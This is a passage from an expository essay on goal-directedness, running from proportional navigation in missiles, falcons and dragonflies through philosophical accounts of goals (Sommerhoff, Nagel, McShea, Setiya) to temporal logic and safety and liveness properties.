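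For each pass, they simulated the path the bird would have flown under proportional navigation, using the value of *N* that fitted best. They did the same for a rival rule, which makes the bird turn faster the further its heading is from the target. A simulation succeeded if its average error from the real path was below 1 per cent of the distance flown, over at least the last two seconds. Proportional navigation succeeded for 46 of the 55 passes and the rival rule for 35. The median value of *N* was 2.6, a little below the range for missiles. They argue that a lower value suits a bird because *N* multiplies any error in judging how fast the line of sight is rotating, and a bird's senses are probably noisier than a missile's sensors.

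The comparison was fair because each rule had one adjustable number per pass, but it included only two rules, and both fit the nearly straight flights. The strongest evidence comes from the flights with sharp turns, where proportional navigation reproduced the curved approaches and even a hairpin turn that one bird made after missing a moving lure.

Later work suggests that the rule is adapted to the hunter. In *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law* (2021), Brighton, Chapman and colleagues recorded captive-bred gyrfalcons on their first flights at robotic targets. The same rule fitted, but with a lower *N*, which gave slower turns and longer paths. *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* (2019) found that a mixture of the two rules best fitted Harris's hawks, which pursue erratic prey at close quarters.

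However, a rule that fits a bird's flight path well doesn't show what the bird is steering towards. *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points in dense aerial prey aggregations* (2022) analysed 62 attacks by hawks on swarms of bats. Proportional navigation fitted better than the rival rule if each hawk was assumed to be following the bat it finally grabbed at. But the study found no evidence that the bat's path had influenced the hawk's steering. The hawks appear to have aimed at a fixed point in the swarm and seized whatever was there.

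### Dragonflies

A missile or a falcon can follow the turning rule without predicting anything, but dragonflies seem to do more. At the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues studied how dragonflies hunt, and they published the results in *Nature* in December 2014. The University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature* describes the indoor arena the team built, which they gave natural scenery and bright artificial daylight because dragonflies usually refuse to hunt in a laboratory. They put reflective markers on the insects and filmed them with high-speed cameras. The prey was either a fruit fly or a bead. According to HHMI, the medical institute that runs the campus, the bead was on a pulley and the experimenters could move it as they liked.

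A dragonfly catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time, in less than half a second. Most of its manoeuvres line its body up with the prey's flight path so that it can approach from below, rather than responding to changes in the prey's motion. As its body turns, its head rotates the other way at almost exactly the same time, which keeps the prey's image still on its eyes.

The timing is the main evidence for prediction. Bin, Mischiati and colleagues note that visual processing alone takes at least 20 milliseconds in an insect such as a dragonfly, so a head movement made in response to the image slipping would come too late. When the bead moved at constant speed, the dragonfly's head compensated for both its body's turns and the bead's movement. They infer that the nervous system contains a model of the body and a model of the prey's motion, though both may be very simple. The dragonfly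 then uses vision to respond to whatever the models did not predict.

Monkeys show a similar difference between predictable and unpredictable targets. Their eyes follow a target on a regular path with a delay of 2 to 20 milliseconds, but take 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond to an unexpected jump. One would expect this if the brain contained a model of regular motion, as the internal model principle suggests. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because neither the tracking nor the nervous system meets its conditions exactly.

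The dragonfly's flight path is much weaker evidence of prediction than its head movements are. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a 2016 review, reports that after hundreds of recorded captures, several steering rules fitted the flight paths equally well. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, reconstructed the hunting flights of a robber fly and a killer fly and accounted for them with the simple turning rule, which needs no prediction. So interception alone doesn't show that an animal predicts where its prey will be.

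The dragonfly also combines two kinds of goal in half a second. Its hunt ends when it catches the prey in its legs. It keeps the prey's image still only to make that catch, but keeping the image still is never complete in itself, just as a camera never finishes keeping a runner in frame.

### One rule, two descriptions

So far, proportional navigation has been a way of correcting an error. The error is the rotation of the line of sight, and the pursuer turns to remove it. Palumbo and colleagues derive the same rule in a completely different way, by looking for the cheapest flight. They give every possible flight a cost:

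cost = ½*b* × (final miss distance)² + ½ × (sideways acceleration)², added up over the whole flight

The number *b* determines how much a miss matters compared with effort. If *b* grows without limit, the missile has to hit, and the problem is to find the hit that takes the least effort. The answer is to accelerate sideways at each moment by

*a* = 3(*y* + *vt*)/*t*²

where *y* is how far the target is to one side, *v* is how fast that distance is growing, and *t* is the time left. The part in brackets is the distance by which the missile would miss if neither side turned again.

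In the example, the pursuer heading due north is closing at speed 2 from 10 units away, so *t* is 5. The target is straight ahead but moving sideways at speed 1, so the pursuer would miss by 5. The formula gives an acceleration of 3 × 5/25 = 0.6. The line of sight rotates at 0.1 radians per time unit, so under the turning rule with *N* = 3 the pursuer turns at 0.3. At speed 2, this is also a sideways acceleration of 0.6. The formula and the rule agree in general, not only here, and this is where the figure of 3 comes from.

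The missile can therefore be described both as removing an error and as following the flight that takes the least effort of all those that end in a hit. The second description ranks whole flights by their total effort from launch to impact. But the missile doesn't have to represent any ranking, because a sensor and a fixed multiplier are enough to steer it. Whether such a device has a goal at all is a separate dispute.

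The descriptions predict different flights when the assumptions behind the derivation fail. The derivation assumes that the target flies straight, that both speeds are constant, that the missile responds instantly and that the angles are small. Against a target in a hard, steady turn, a missile that keeps to the simple rule with *N* = 3 ends up needing three times the target's acceleration. The least-effort flight peaks at only 1.5 times the target's acceleration, but to follow it the missile must add a term for that acceleration. Palumbo and colleagues warn that estimates of the target's acceleration can be so noisy that the missile would do better without them. An observer could use a turning target to tell whether a device follows a fixed rule or recalculates the least-effort flight.

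The evidence from falcons is less clear. Their median *N* of 2.6 is close to the ideal of 3, and it was the same for thrown and towed lures. The birds could be following a fixed rule, but the flight that takes the least effort against a turning target also uses a constant of 3, with the extra term added. *N* also varied between passes by more than fitting errors could explain. Brighton and colleagues suggest that a bird might sometimes try to save time or avoid obstacles instead of saving effort, and that each aim would have its own best value of *N*. That is plausible, but it makes the claim that the birds optimise their flight hard to refute, because almost any flight can be described as optimal if we can choose a new aim for each one.

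## From 1950: persistence and plasticity as marks of a goal

A torpedo changes course when its target does, whereas the clock in Taylor's example would have stopped at the same moment whatever the date. After 1950 several writers built definitions of goal-directedness on this difference, using two marks, plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity with respect to an outcome if it can reach the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It has persistence if it stays on course for the outcome by compensating for disturbances. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, illustrates both with a falcon. The bird can reach nearby prey from anywhere in a grassy field, and it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something blocks its path.

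Neither definition mentions wants or intentions, so neither is circular. An observer can also test for both marks by changing the conditions and watching the result, without knowing how the system works inside. But both definitions refer to an outcome, and it isn't obvious that the outcome can be anything but a final state.

### Sommerhoff's matched pairs

In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff defined a relation that he called directive correlation. It connects four things:

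- *C*, an earlier event or condition, which he called the coenetic variable
- *E*, a later circumstance in the environment
- *R*, the system's response, which occurs at the same time as *E*
- *G*, a still later result, which he called the focal condition

The response *R* is directively correlated with the circumstance *E* if *C* could have been different, a different *C* would have changed both *E* and *R*, and each *R* leads to *G* when it occurs with its matching *E* but not with another.

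Suppose a missile is directly south of an aircraft and flies twice as fast. To hit the aircraft, the missile must head 30 degrees east of north if the aircraft flies east, and 30 degrees west of north if it flies west. *C* is the pilot's choice of direction. It changes the aircraft's course through the controls and the missile's heading through the missile's sensor, so the missile has the right heading in both cases.

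The definition doesn't require feedback, so it also covers a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim. The frog's position just before the strike affects both where the frog will be and where the snake lunges.

*G* is only a condition at a later time, so it doesn't have to be a last state or a best one. It can be a relation between two moving things, such as contact between a missile and an aircraft. For a thermostat, *C* might be a change in the weather, *E* the rate at which the room loses heat, *R* the heater's output, and *G* a room temperature of about 20 degrees at some later moment. Any later moment will do, so there is a separate correlation for each one, and none of them completes the task.

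Open-ended improvement is harder to express. A wet spring makes people want umbrellas and leads a merchant to stock them. Had the spring been dry, people would have wanted sunhats and the merchant would have stocked those instead. The merchant's stock is directively correlated with demand, with making a profit as *G*. But a profit of ten pounds satisfies *G* as fully as a profit of ten thousand, and the merchant cares about the difference. We could redefine *G* as the largest profit available that season, a target that moves with the market. That works, but only because it adds a ranking of profits that Sommerhoff's definition doesn't supply.

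### Braithwaite's range of conditions

Richard Braithwaite's 1953 account starts with a system in a given state and a type of event, Γ, that might end its behaviour. The field-conditions are everything outside the system that affects the result. Together with the system's initial state, each set of field-conditions determines a chain of events, and some of these chains end in Γ. Braithwaite called the class of all sets of field-conditions that lead to Γ the variancy. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member.

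For a missile, Γ is contact with the target, and the variancy contains every combination of wind and evasive flying that still ends in a hit. If the target's pilot can escape only by diving sharply, the variancy includes every flight without a sharp dive. A moving target causes no difficulty for the definition, because the target's movements are part of the conditions and contact is a relation between missile and target.

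The thermostat does cause a problem, because its behaviour doesn't end when the room reaches 20 degrees. We could divide the night into episodes that each begin with a cold room and end at 20. But a faulty heater that passed 20 degrees and went on to 30 would then succeed in every episode. It is better to replace the final event with a condition on a whole period, such as the room staying between 19 and 21 degrees from midnight to six. Neither repair is enough for the merchant. We could require the chain to end with the merchant richer than at the start of the year, but this again counts every gain as equal.

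### Nagel's compensating parts

Ernest Nagel's account, published in 1961 and revised in 1977, describes how a system's parts work together. As Tugby sets it out in *Teleology*, *S* is the system, *E* is its environment and *G* is the goal state, which must be distinctive of the system and not an accident. *S* has parts *A*, *B* and *C* that affect whether it is in *G*. The variables *Ax*, *By* and *Cz* give the condition of each part, and *Fw* can represent the environment.

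Suppose a system *S* is in *G*. A primary variation is a change in one variable that would take *S* out of *G* if the other variables stayed the same. *S* is directively organised towards *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, other parts change in such a way that *S* is still in *G* afterwards, or at least tending towards it. No system can compensate for everything, so the definition applies within a range of variations. A system is more directively organised if that range is wider.

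A room at 20 degrees might lose 1 kilowatt of heat while its heater supplies 1 kilowatt on average. Opening a window raises the loss to 2 kilowatts. The room would cool if the heater's output stayed the same, so this increase in heat loss is a primary variation. The thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, which raises its average output to 2 kilowatts and keeps the room at 20 degrees. If the heater can supply at most 3 kilowatts, the system can cope with losses up to that figure. A bigger heater would make the system more goal-directed by Nagel's standard, even with the same thermostat.

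This definition suits goals that are never completed. One of Nagel's main examples was the human body keeping the water content of its blood at 90 per cent. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) compares Nagel's view with a rival one held by the biologist Ernst Mayr, for whom a goal-directed process follows an evolved program and stops when it reaches its endpoint. Yet Mayr's examples included the regulation of body temperature, which doesn't stop when the body reaches 37 degrees. Either the endpoint is only a condition to be restored, as in Nagel's account, or temperature regulation doesn't fit Mayr's definition.

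A missile is not in contact with its target until the end, so it satisfies Nagel's definition only through the phrase "tending towards". Alternatively, we could take *G* to be the state of being on a collision course, which the missile can be in for most of its flight. When the target's pilot turns, the missile leaves this state, and its fins move to return it to a collision course. *G* is then a relation to a moving target rather than a final state.

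The merchant fits Nagel's definition badly, because it describes how a system maintains a state, and the merchant is trying to get richer. If *G* were a fortune of exactly a million pounds, a windfall of 100,000 would be a primary variation, and a system organised to preserve *G* would get rid of the money. The merchant makes up for losses but keeps gains. We could change *G* to having at least as large a fortune as ever before, a minimum that rises with each success. This would explain why the merchant works to recover from a fire, but not why the merchant keeps trading after recovering the loss.

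### The mouse that isn't there

In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised two problems for such accounts. A cat crouches in front of a hole, waiting for a mouse, but the hole is empty. The cat's behaviour seems to have a goal, although there is nothing for it to be aimed at.

The problem is worst for accounts that rely on signals from the target, such as Rosenblueth and colleagues'. Negative feedback needs a continuing input that shows how far the system still has to go. If a ship goes silent and moves away, a torpedo might steer by the last bearing it recorded, but it can no longer correct its error. If the ship never existed, the torpedo has no recorded bearing either. Plasticity also fails if we take it literally, because no route leads to a mouse that isn't there. Tugby's example is scientists searching for a chemical element that doesn't exist.

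A missile that chases a decoy flare gets plenty of signals, and its feedback works perfectly. Tugby thinks its goal is still to destroy the aircraft. But if the missile would steer the same way towards any sufficiently hot object, its behaviour gives us no reason to say that its goal is the aircraft rather than the nearest strong source of heat. If the goal is the heat source, a missile that hits a flare has succeeded. To call the hit a mistake, we need a standard of success that doesn't come from the missile's behaviour, such as what its designers built it to do.

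The usual reply to the example of the empty hole is to define the goal by what would happen in other circumstances. On this view, the cat is waiting for a mouse because it would chase one that came out, and keep chasing if the mouse dodged. Sommerhoff's definition already had this form, and Nagel sometimes put his own in similar terms. Scheffler recognised that Braithwaite could revise his definition in a similar way by dropping the requirement that the actual chain of events reach the goal.

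But a system can have a goal and still not behave as the reply predicts. Tugby imagines that, just as the mouse appears, the cat's owner offers it salmon, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. The cat had been waiting for a mouse, but it would not have caught one. In Scheffler's example, a dog shut in a cave paws at the door. Tugby adds that if someone opened it, the dog might feel the freezing air and stay inside.

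Andrew Woodfield suggested excluding obstacles from the circumstances we consider. But the list of possible obstacles is endless, and defining an obstacle as anything that prevents the result makes the claim empty, because a cushion, like a cat, would then catch the mouse unless something prevented it. Another proposal is to consider only cases in which the animal's relevant inner properties stay the same. This excludes the salmon case, but not outside interference, such as shadows that make a hunting bird misjudge every strike.

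These cases refute any definition that equates having a goal with a single conditional statement. They are a weaker objection to using such statements as evidence of a goal. For example, an experimenter who brought out a mouse on twenty different days, usually without salmon, would learn a good deal about what the cat was waiting for.

Another reply, which Frederick Adams gave in 1979, puts the goal inside the system. He argued that feedback compares the system's condition with a representation of the target, so the target itself needn't exist. In a thermostat, the dial's position represents the temperature to be reached, even if the heater is broken and the room never reaches it. Tugby objects that a thermostat isn't complex enough to represent anything to itself, except metaphorically. The dial does have a causal role, since turning it changes the temperature at which the heater switches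 off. But many moving-target systems contain nothing like a dial. A missile under proportional navigation turns in response to the rotation of its line of sight to the target aircraft, and no part of it needs to represent the aircraft or the place where they will meet.

### Too many goals

Scheffler's other problem is that the same behaviour fits many goals. The crouching cat would go after a mouse if one appeared, and it would also go after a bowl of cream. If what the cat would do determines its goal, it seems to be waiting for cream as well.

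One answer is to ask what the crouching depends on. Suppose the cat leaves if we block the hole or remove every trace of mice. Suppose also that it never crouches at a hole when all it has found is cream elsewhere in the house. Its crouching then depends on signs of mice, not cream. The cat may like cream just as much, but cream doesn't explain why it is sitting at the hole.

Tests of this kind can separate goals that normally go together. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down over the course of the day. Wright claimed that this behaviour has the goal of keeping the light around them constant and the function of keeping their oxygen supply constant. Light and oxygen normally vary together, but an experimenter with a lamp can change the light without changing the oxygen, and the plankton follow the light. Okasha notes that the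 benefit of the behaviour is more likely to be avoiding predators, but the method is sound.

The same method gives an awkward result for the thermostat. If someone holds a candle under its sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. The device evidently keeps the sensor at 20 degrees, and it keeps the room at 20 only because the two are normally at the same temperature. Anyone who says its real goal is a warm room has to appeal to the purpose of whoever installed it.

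Some descriptions of a goal will also fit the results of every test anyone has carried out. A cat after mice and a cat after small, warm, squeaking animals will behave alike until someone tests them with a convincing toy. For Nagel, this was more than a problem of evidence, because if behaviour alone determines what a goal is, and it fits two goals equally well, there is no further fact about which one the cat has.

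### The marble in the bowl

Scheffler's problems suggest that the accounts exclude some real goals. Another objection is that they also attribute goals to systems that have none. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, which looks like plasticity, and it returns there after every push, which looks like persistence. A pendulum also comes to rest at its lowest point after a gust of wind. Nagel did not want to count either as goal-directed.

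Following Sommerhoff, he required the controlling variables to be independent of one another, a condition he called orthogonality. His example was the Watt governor on a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any arm speed, so the two depend on each other only because someone has linked them. In the bowl, the relevant variables are the marble's displacement and the force pulling it back, and these cannot be disconnected because the laws of motion connect them.

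*Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) rejects this requirement because there seems to be no principled way to tell lawlike processes from others. A governor obeys the laws of nature as strictly as a marble does. Nagel could answer that the test is whether the parts can vary separately when disconnected, as the governor's can. But so can the parts of a door with a spring that pulls it shut. Once the spring is unhooked, the door can be at any angle whatever the length of the spring. The door therefore passes Nagel's test, although it seems no more goal-directed than the marble.

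Requiring negative feedback would exclude the marble and the pendulum, and probably the door too, since none of them senses an error and uses the reading to control a separate source of power. The drawback is that it would also exclude the snake's strike. Other writers count the marble as goal-directed and treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The marble returns to the bottom of the bowl after a push but not after someone lifts it out, so it can recover from a far narrower range of disturbances than a missile can. Researchers have since tried to measure such differences.

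Both options still exclude an ordinary clock. It lacks persistence with respect to the correct time, because nothing in it corrects an error.

### McShea's fields

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, kept persistence and plasticity but looked for their cause outside the system. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), McShea proposed that every goal-directed system consists of something moving within a larger structure, which directs it without determining its every movement. McShea later called this structure a field. A torpedo moves within the sound spreading from a ship, a bacterium within a chemical gradient around its food, and a sea turtle within the Earth's magnetic field, which guides it back wherever it drifts.

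McShea offers this as an empirical claim about how such systems work, not a definition. A car could in theory drive across a city without outside guidance by following a stored list of every turn of the wheel, but the slightest error would ruin the journey.

McShea also defines the two marks differently from Nagel. Persistence is returning to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity is finding the trajectory from many starting points. A trajectory doesn't need an end. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe a dung beetle that rolls its ball away from the dung pile before other beetles can steal it. They give its goal as "away from the dung pile". Experimenters found that beetles kept to straight lines when they could see the Milky Way and became disoriented when small shields blocked their view of the sky. The experiment gives no sign that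 the beetle's steering depends on an end-state, though one could posit one, such as being a safe distance away.

A target that carries its field along is harder for the theory to accommodate, because McShea requires a field to be stable for a long time compared with the movements of whatever it guides. Suppose a torpedo is twice as fast as the ship it is chasing. When the torpedo has covered 1,000 metres, the ship and the sound field around it have moved 500. If stability means staying in one place, the sound field is not stable, and the torpedo, the theory's main example, does not meet McShea's requirement.

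The requirement makes more sense if we compare how fast the field changes with how fast the torpedo can correct its course. The sound remains loudest at the ship, so the relevant rate is how fast the ship's bearing from the torpedo changes. At a distance of 10 units, a target moving sideways at speed 1 changes its bearing by 5.7 degrees per time unit, which a quick-turning pursuer can easily match. At a distance of 1 unit, the same movement changes the bearing by 57 degrees per time unit. The field can therefore be stable enough for most of the chase but too unstable in the last moments, when a sharp turn by the target is most likely to cause a miss.

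The field also doesn't move rigidly with the ship. Sound travels about 1,500 metres per second in water, so a torpedo 1,500 metres away detects the ship where it was about a second earlier. If the ship disappeared, the torpedo would still receive its sound for another second. This supports McShea's view that the field around the torpedo, rather than the target, guides it directly. But once the last of the sound has passed, the field no longer guides the torpedo, and a torpedo that circles in search of the ship is in the same position as the cat at the empty hole.

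McShea has a possible answer for the cat in *Teleology*, which suggests that a want is itself a field, a large and slowly changing brain state that directs thought and behaviour from above. Babcock and McShea allow a field to lie inside an organism as long as it is outside the part it guides. McShea admits that this account of wants is speculative. It also gives up much of what made the theory distinctive, because it accounts for the mouse's absence only by having something inside the cat take over the guidance.

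A field alone can't determine the goal. In one of McShea's examples, the same neon sign guides people to a restaurant and a moth to the sign itself, while a coyote keeps away from both. They respond differently because they are built differently, like the earlier pair of machines, one seeking light and one avoiding it. McShea's claim that the field is the only possible source of information about the goal is true only of the target's location.

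Trajectories can also include open-ended improvement, but "return" can then mean returning to the old path or just to growth. Suppose a merchant's fortune grows by 5 per cent a year until a fire destroys half of it. If it then grows at 5 per cent again, it will always be half of what it would have been, so it never returns to its old path. A merchant who worked until the fortune was back on that path would be following a schedule, which is a moving target with a definite value each year. If returning to growth is enough, the merchant is persistent, but so is a savings account after a withdrawal. The account earns interest in the same way whatever happens, while the merchant changes suppliers, products and prices until the business grows again. To tell them apart, we have to look at both the path of the fortune and whether the system changes its methods when they stop producing gains.

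## From 1957: activities and goals that are never completed

A merchant trying to get richer and a person out for a walk with no destination both have no point at which to stop. People spend much of their lives on things they can't finish, such as looking after their health or keeping up a friendship. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked how such activities differ from tasks with an end. Computer scientists encountered the same difference when they had to specify what a program that never stops should do.

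### Walking home and going for a walk

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle contrasted two kinds of action. A *kinesis*, or process, is incomplete for as long as it lasts. Learning a theorem is an example, since anyone who is still learning it hasn't yet learned it. The other kind is *energeia*, often translated as activity, which includes thinking, living well and seeing, since anyone who is seeing something has already seen it. The passage is hard to interpret, partly because Aristotle lists walking as a process. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, follows the scholar Aryeh Kosman in taking this to mean walking from one place to another.

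Zeno Vendler's article *Verbs and Times* (1957) turned a similar contrast into a classification of verbs. Vendler called pushing a cart an activity and drawing a circle an accomplishment. We ask how long someone pushed the cart for, but how long it took them to draw the circle. Someone who stops pushing halfway down the road has still pushed a cart, while someone who stops halfway round has not drawn a circle. He also listed achievements, such as reaching a summit, which happen in an instant, and states, such as knowing a fact.

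Anthony Kenny's *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963) used a test of tense much like Aristotle's. Someone who is building a house has not yet built it, so Kenny called building a house a performance. Someone who is keeping a secret has already kept it, so keeping a secret is an activity. Kenny held that every performance consists in bringing it about that something is the case. Washing the dishes, for example, is bringing it about that the dishes are clean. Performances therefore have an end-state, which activities lack. By this test, hitting an aircraft is a performance and keeping a runner in frame is an activity.

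Setiya borrows the words "telic" and "atelic" from linguistics for much the same distinction. A telic activity, such as walking home or writing an essay, aims at a final state in which it is finished. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk or studying philosophy, has no such state, so one can stop doing it, and eventually will, but can't complete it. Setiya counts squaring the circle as telic, although it is impossible, because the person attempting it aims to finish it. Setiya counts listing all the prime numbers as telic for the same reason, although there are infinitely many.

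Setiya thinks that a life devoted to telic aims defeats itself, because completing a project removes it from one's life. He compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". His remedy is to reverse means and ends, for example by writing an essay in order to study Aristotle rather than studying Aristotle in order to write an essay.

The reversal might not change anything an observer could see. In an interview for MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya agreed that most of what people do fits both descriptions. The difference may show only when circumstances change. If a driver offers a lift to two people walking along the same road, the one who just wants to get home will accept, and the one who wants to walk will decline.

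Getting richer is harder to classify. By Kenny's test it is an activity, since a merchant who is getting richer has already got richer. But Setiya also describes a person engaged in an atelic activity as already having as much of the end as they could ever have. That fits someone on a stroll but not the merchant, who has some of what they want and would prefer more.

Kauppinen's *Against Seizing the Day* distinguishes strongly atelic activities from weakly atelic ones. Strongly atelic activities, such as wandering through a park, have no aim beyond themselves. Weakly atelic activities, such as raising children, running a business or governing a country, have a further aim but no finishing point. A government can fail to govern well even though governing well is never finished.

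### Does an activity with no finishing point have a goal?

If a person out for a stroll has already achieved their goal, the purpose of their next step is unclear. A goal usually explains an action by a gap between how things are and how the agent wants them to be, and here there seems to be no gap.

Activities and goals that are never completed are a serious problem for some philosophers' definitions of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes Candace Vogler's view that an intentional action is a series of steps towards a termination point. A cook making a salad chops the nuts, slices the persimmons, adds watercress, tosses everything with the dressing, and is done. The termination point determines which steps are rational. Chopping the nuts is rational because it leads to a salad, but continuing to chop them after the salad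 is ready is not. Vogler accepts that people also act for other kinds of reason, but holds that the actions these reasons organise must already have this step-by-step structure.

Mylonaki (2018) explains how philosophers with views like Vogler's can account for someone who cycles for the sake of their health. They can treat the morning's ride as the action, since it can be completed, and health as a general principle that the ride exemplifies. On this view, the ride is not a step towards health in the way that gathering one's tools is a step towards repairing a bicycle.

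Sebastian Rödl's *Self-Consciousness* (2007) distinguishes finite ends, which correspond roughly to Setiya's telic activities, from infinite ends, which a person can achieve and still have as ends. Setiya notes that Rödl counts health as an infinite end, although health is a state and not an activity. The cyclist who is healthy today will still have health as an end tomorrow. In a review of the book, Longuenesse explains that finite ends stem from particular desires, while infinite ends give an action its unity. Rödl argues that desires can't provide this unity because they change. For example, the cyclist's desire to ride may disappear when it rains, but concern for health still connects yesterday's ride with today's breakfast and an early night.

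Mylonaki thinks that opponents of infinite ends rely on the false assumption that an activity can't bring someone closer to an end it already realises. A couple who share their lives do so from the start, but they may do so more fully after ten years than after one. Mylonaki argues that the death of one partner isn't a finishing point for this activity, because it isn't something the couple do to complete it, unlike entering a shop at the end of a walk there. The same reasoning works for a camera that follows a runner until its battery goes flat.

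Vogler's side has a point that many endless goals depend on tasks that can be finished, but this is no reason to deny that they are goals. Setiya concedes that spending time with friends means doing something with them, and that most of the things they might do can be finished. Kauppinen adds that a person can't coherently do philosophy for its own sake while believing that it doesn't matter whether they solve the problem in front of them.

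Some endless goals don't depend on such tasks. The camera turns continuously as the runner moves, so any division of its movement into finished steps would be arbitrary. We can still judge a turn by whether it keeps the runner in frame. A termination point is therefore only one way to tell good steps from bad ones. The stroll is a weaker case for infinite ends than the camera or the cyclist, because a step in almost any direction will do, and the stroller can fail only by stopping.

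### Conditions on whole histories

Programmers faced a practical version of this problem. They can check a program that sorts a list by looking at its final output, but an operating system is supposed to keep running, and if it reaches a final state something has probably gone wrong. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to reason about such programs. A formula of temporal logic is true or false of the whole sequence of states a program goes through, so it can express a requirement on a program that has no final state.

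The simplest requirements of this kind are achievement goals and maintenance goals. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a robot has the achievement goal of bringing Sam a cup of coffee and a banana, and the maintenance goals of not making a mess and not hurting anyone.

Temporal logic has an operator for each. If *p* is any condition, ◇*p* means "eventually *p*", and it is true of a history if *p* holds now or at some later moment. □*p* means "always *p*", and it is true if *p* holds now and at every later moment. In the most common version, linear temporal logic, a history is a sequence of moments with no last member. Either operator can replace the other with the help of "not", since *p* always holds exactly when it is not the case that eventually *p* fails:

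□*p* = not ◇(not *p*)

Nesting the operators helps with a thermostat that starts in a cold room, which fails the goal "always warm" at once. ◇□warm, or "eventually always warm", allows a cold start but requires a moment after which the room never cools again, so it is false if people keep opening windows forever. □◇warm, or "always eventually warm", means that at every moment the room either is warm or will be warm later. This allows any number of open windows, but it also allows a room that is warm for one minute a year. An engineer would therefore add a time limit, such as being warm again within an hour of any drop.

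### Four goals as formulas

Let *d* be the distance between a pursuer and its target, *r* the small radius that counts as a hit, and *D* the distance within which a follower must stay. Let *w* be a merchant's fortune now and *w*′ their fortune at the next step.

| Goal | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the target | ◇(*d* < *r*) | Eventually, the distance is less than *r* |
| Stay near the target | □(*d* ≤ *D*) | Always, the distance is at most *D* |
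| Be better off at every step | □(*w*′ > *w*) | Always, the fortune at the next step is greater than the fortune now |
| Pass every threshold in time | For every amount *c*, ◇(*w* > *c*) | For every amount *c*, the fortune eventually exceeds *c* |

The formulas for the merchant go a little beyond basic temporal logic, because one compares amounts at different moments and the other covers infinitely many thresholds. The formulas for the pursuer work whether or not the target moves. A follower with a steady tracking error of 2 units meets the goal of staying near if *D* is 3, but fails if *D* is 1.

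Getting richer can mean being better off at every step or eventually passing every threshold, and neither implies the other. Suppose a merchant has 1 million pounds and gains half a million in the first year, then half the previous year's gain every year after that. This merchant is better off every year but never reaches 2 million. Another merchant gains 2,000 pounds and loses 1,000 in alternate years, for ever. That fortune shrinks every other year but eventually passes every threshold.

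Neither formula accounts for how fast the fortune grows, so one still needs a ranking of histories to say that gaining a million a year is better than gaining a penny a year.

The threshold formula gives another way to describe the task of listing all the primes. Setiya treats the complete list as a finishing point that nobody can reach. But if someone writes down one prime after another forever, the formula "for every prime, eventually it is on the list" is true of that endless history, although the list is incomplete at every moment. So a history can satisfy a goal without containing a moment of completion, even when the goal consists entirely of things to be achieved.

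### Safety and liveness

An observer only ever has a record of what has happened so far, and for some goals no such record can prove failure. Leslie Lamport had introduced the terms for this difference in 1977. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave a formal definition of liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985), and set it beside an exact definition of safety:

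- A condition on histories is a safety property if every history that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation could put right.
- A condition is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the condition.

Staying near the target is a safety property, because a follower that falls too far behind at any moment has failed, whatever it does afterwards. Improving at every step is also a safety property, since a single step without improvement violates it.

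Hitting the target is a liveness property, because the record of a missile that has missed for an hour could still continue with a hit. Passing every threshold is also a liveness property. The record of a merchant who has been bankrupt for thirty years could still continue with a fortune that starts to grow next year and grows without limit.

A finite record can prove that a missile has hit its target, but not that a follower will always stay near, that a merchant will be better off at every future step, or that a fortune will pass every threshold. For the goal of passing every threshold, a finite record can't prove failure either.

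These classifications depend only on what is logically possible, but an observer usually knows more than that. The definition of liveness allows any sequence of states as a continuation, so a missile that has run out of fuel and fallen into the sea could still hit its target. Anyone who knows some physics can rule that out. A deadline also changes the classification. "Hit the target within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because 60 seconds without a hit proves failure. Real missiles have limited fuel and real merchants have limited lives, so an observer can often reach a verdict that the formula alone doesn't support.

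Alpern and Schneider also proved that every condition on histories combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, if a spacecraft must dock without ever exceeding a certain speed, staying within the limit is the safety property and eventually docking is the liveness property.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides the goals of an autonomous system into transient ones, such as parking or charging the battery to 80 per cent, and invariant ones, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a bank balance positive. These are much like achievement and maintenance goals. Sifakis argues that a system has to pursue both kinds together, because transient goals don't prevent harm and a system with only invariant goals may make no progress. For example, a car could avoid collisions by staying in the garage.

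Getting richer fits neither of Sifakis's categories. The merchant never reaches a target at which the goal can be set aside. The merchant also wants more than to keep a positive balance, since someone who wanted only that could stop trading after the first good year.

### A theorem about goals that can be completed

The choice of operators also limits what a recent theorem covers. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent which does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer could reconstruct that model from the agent's choices alone. The internal model principle supports a similar inference for controllers that keep an error at zero, but the 2025 theorem concerns agents that can do many different tasks.

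Its environments have a finite number of states. The agent can see the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and a model of the environment has to get these probabilities right.

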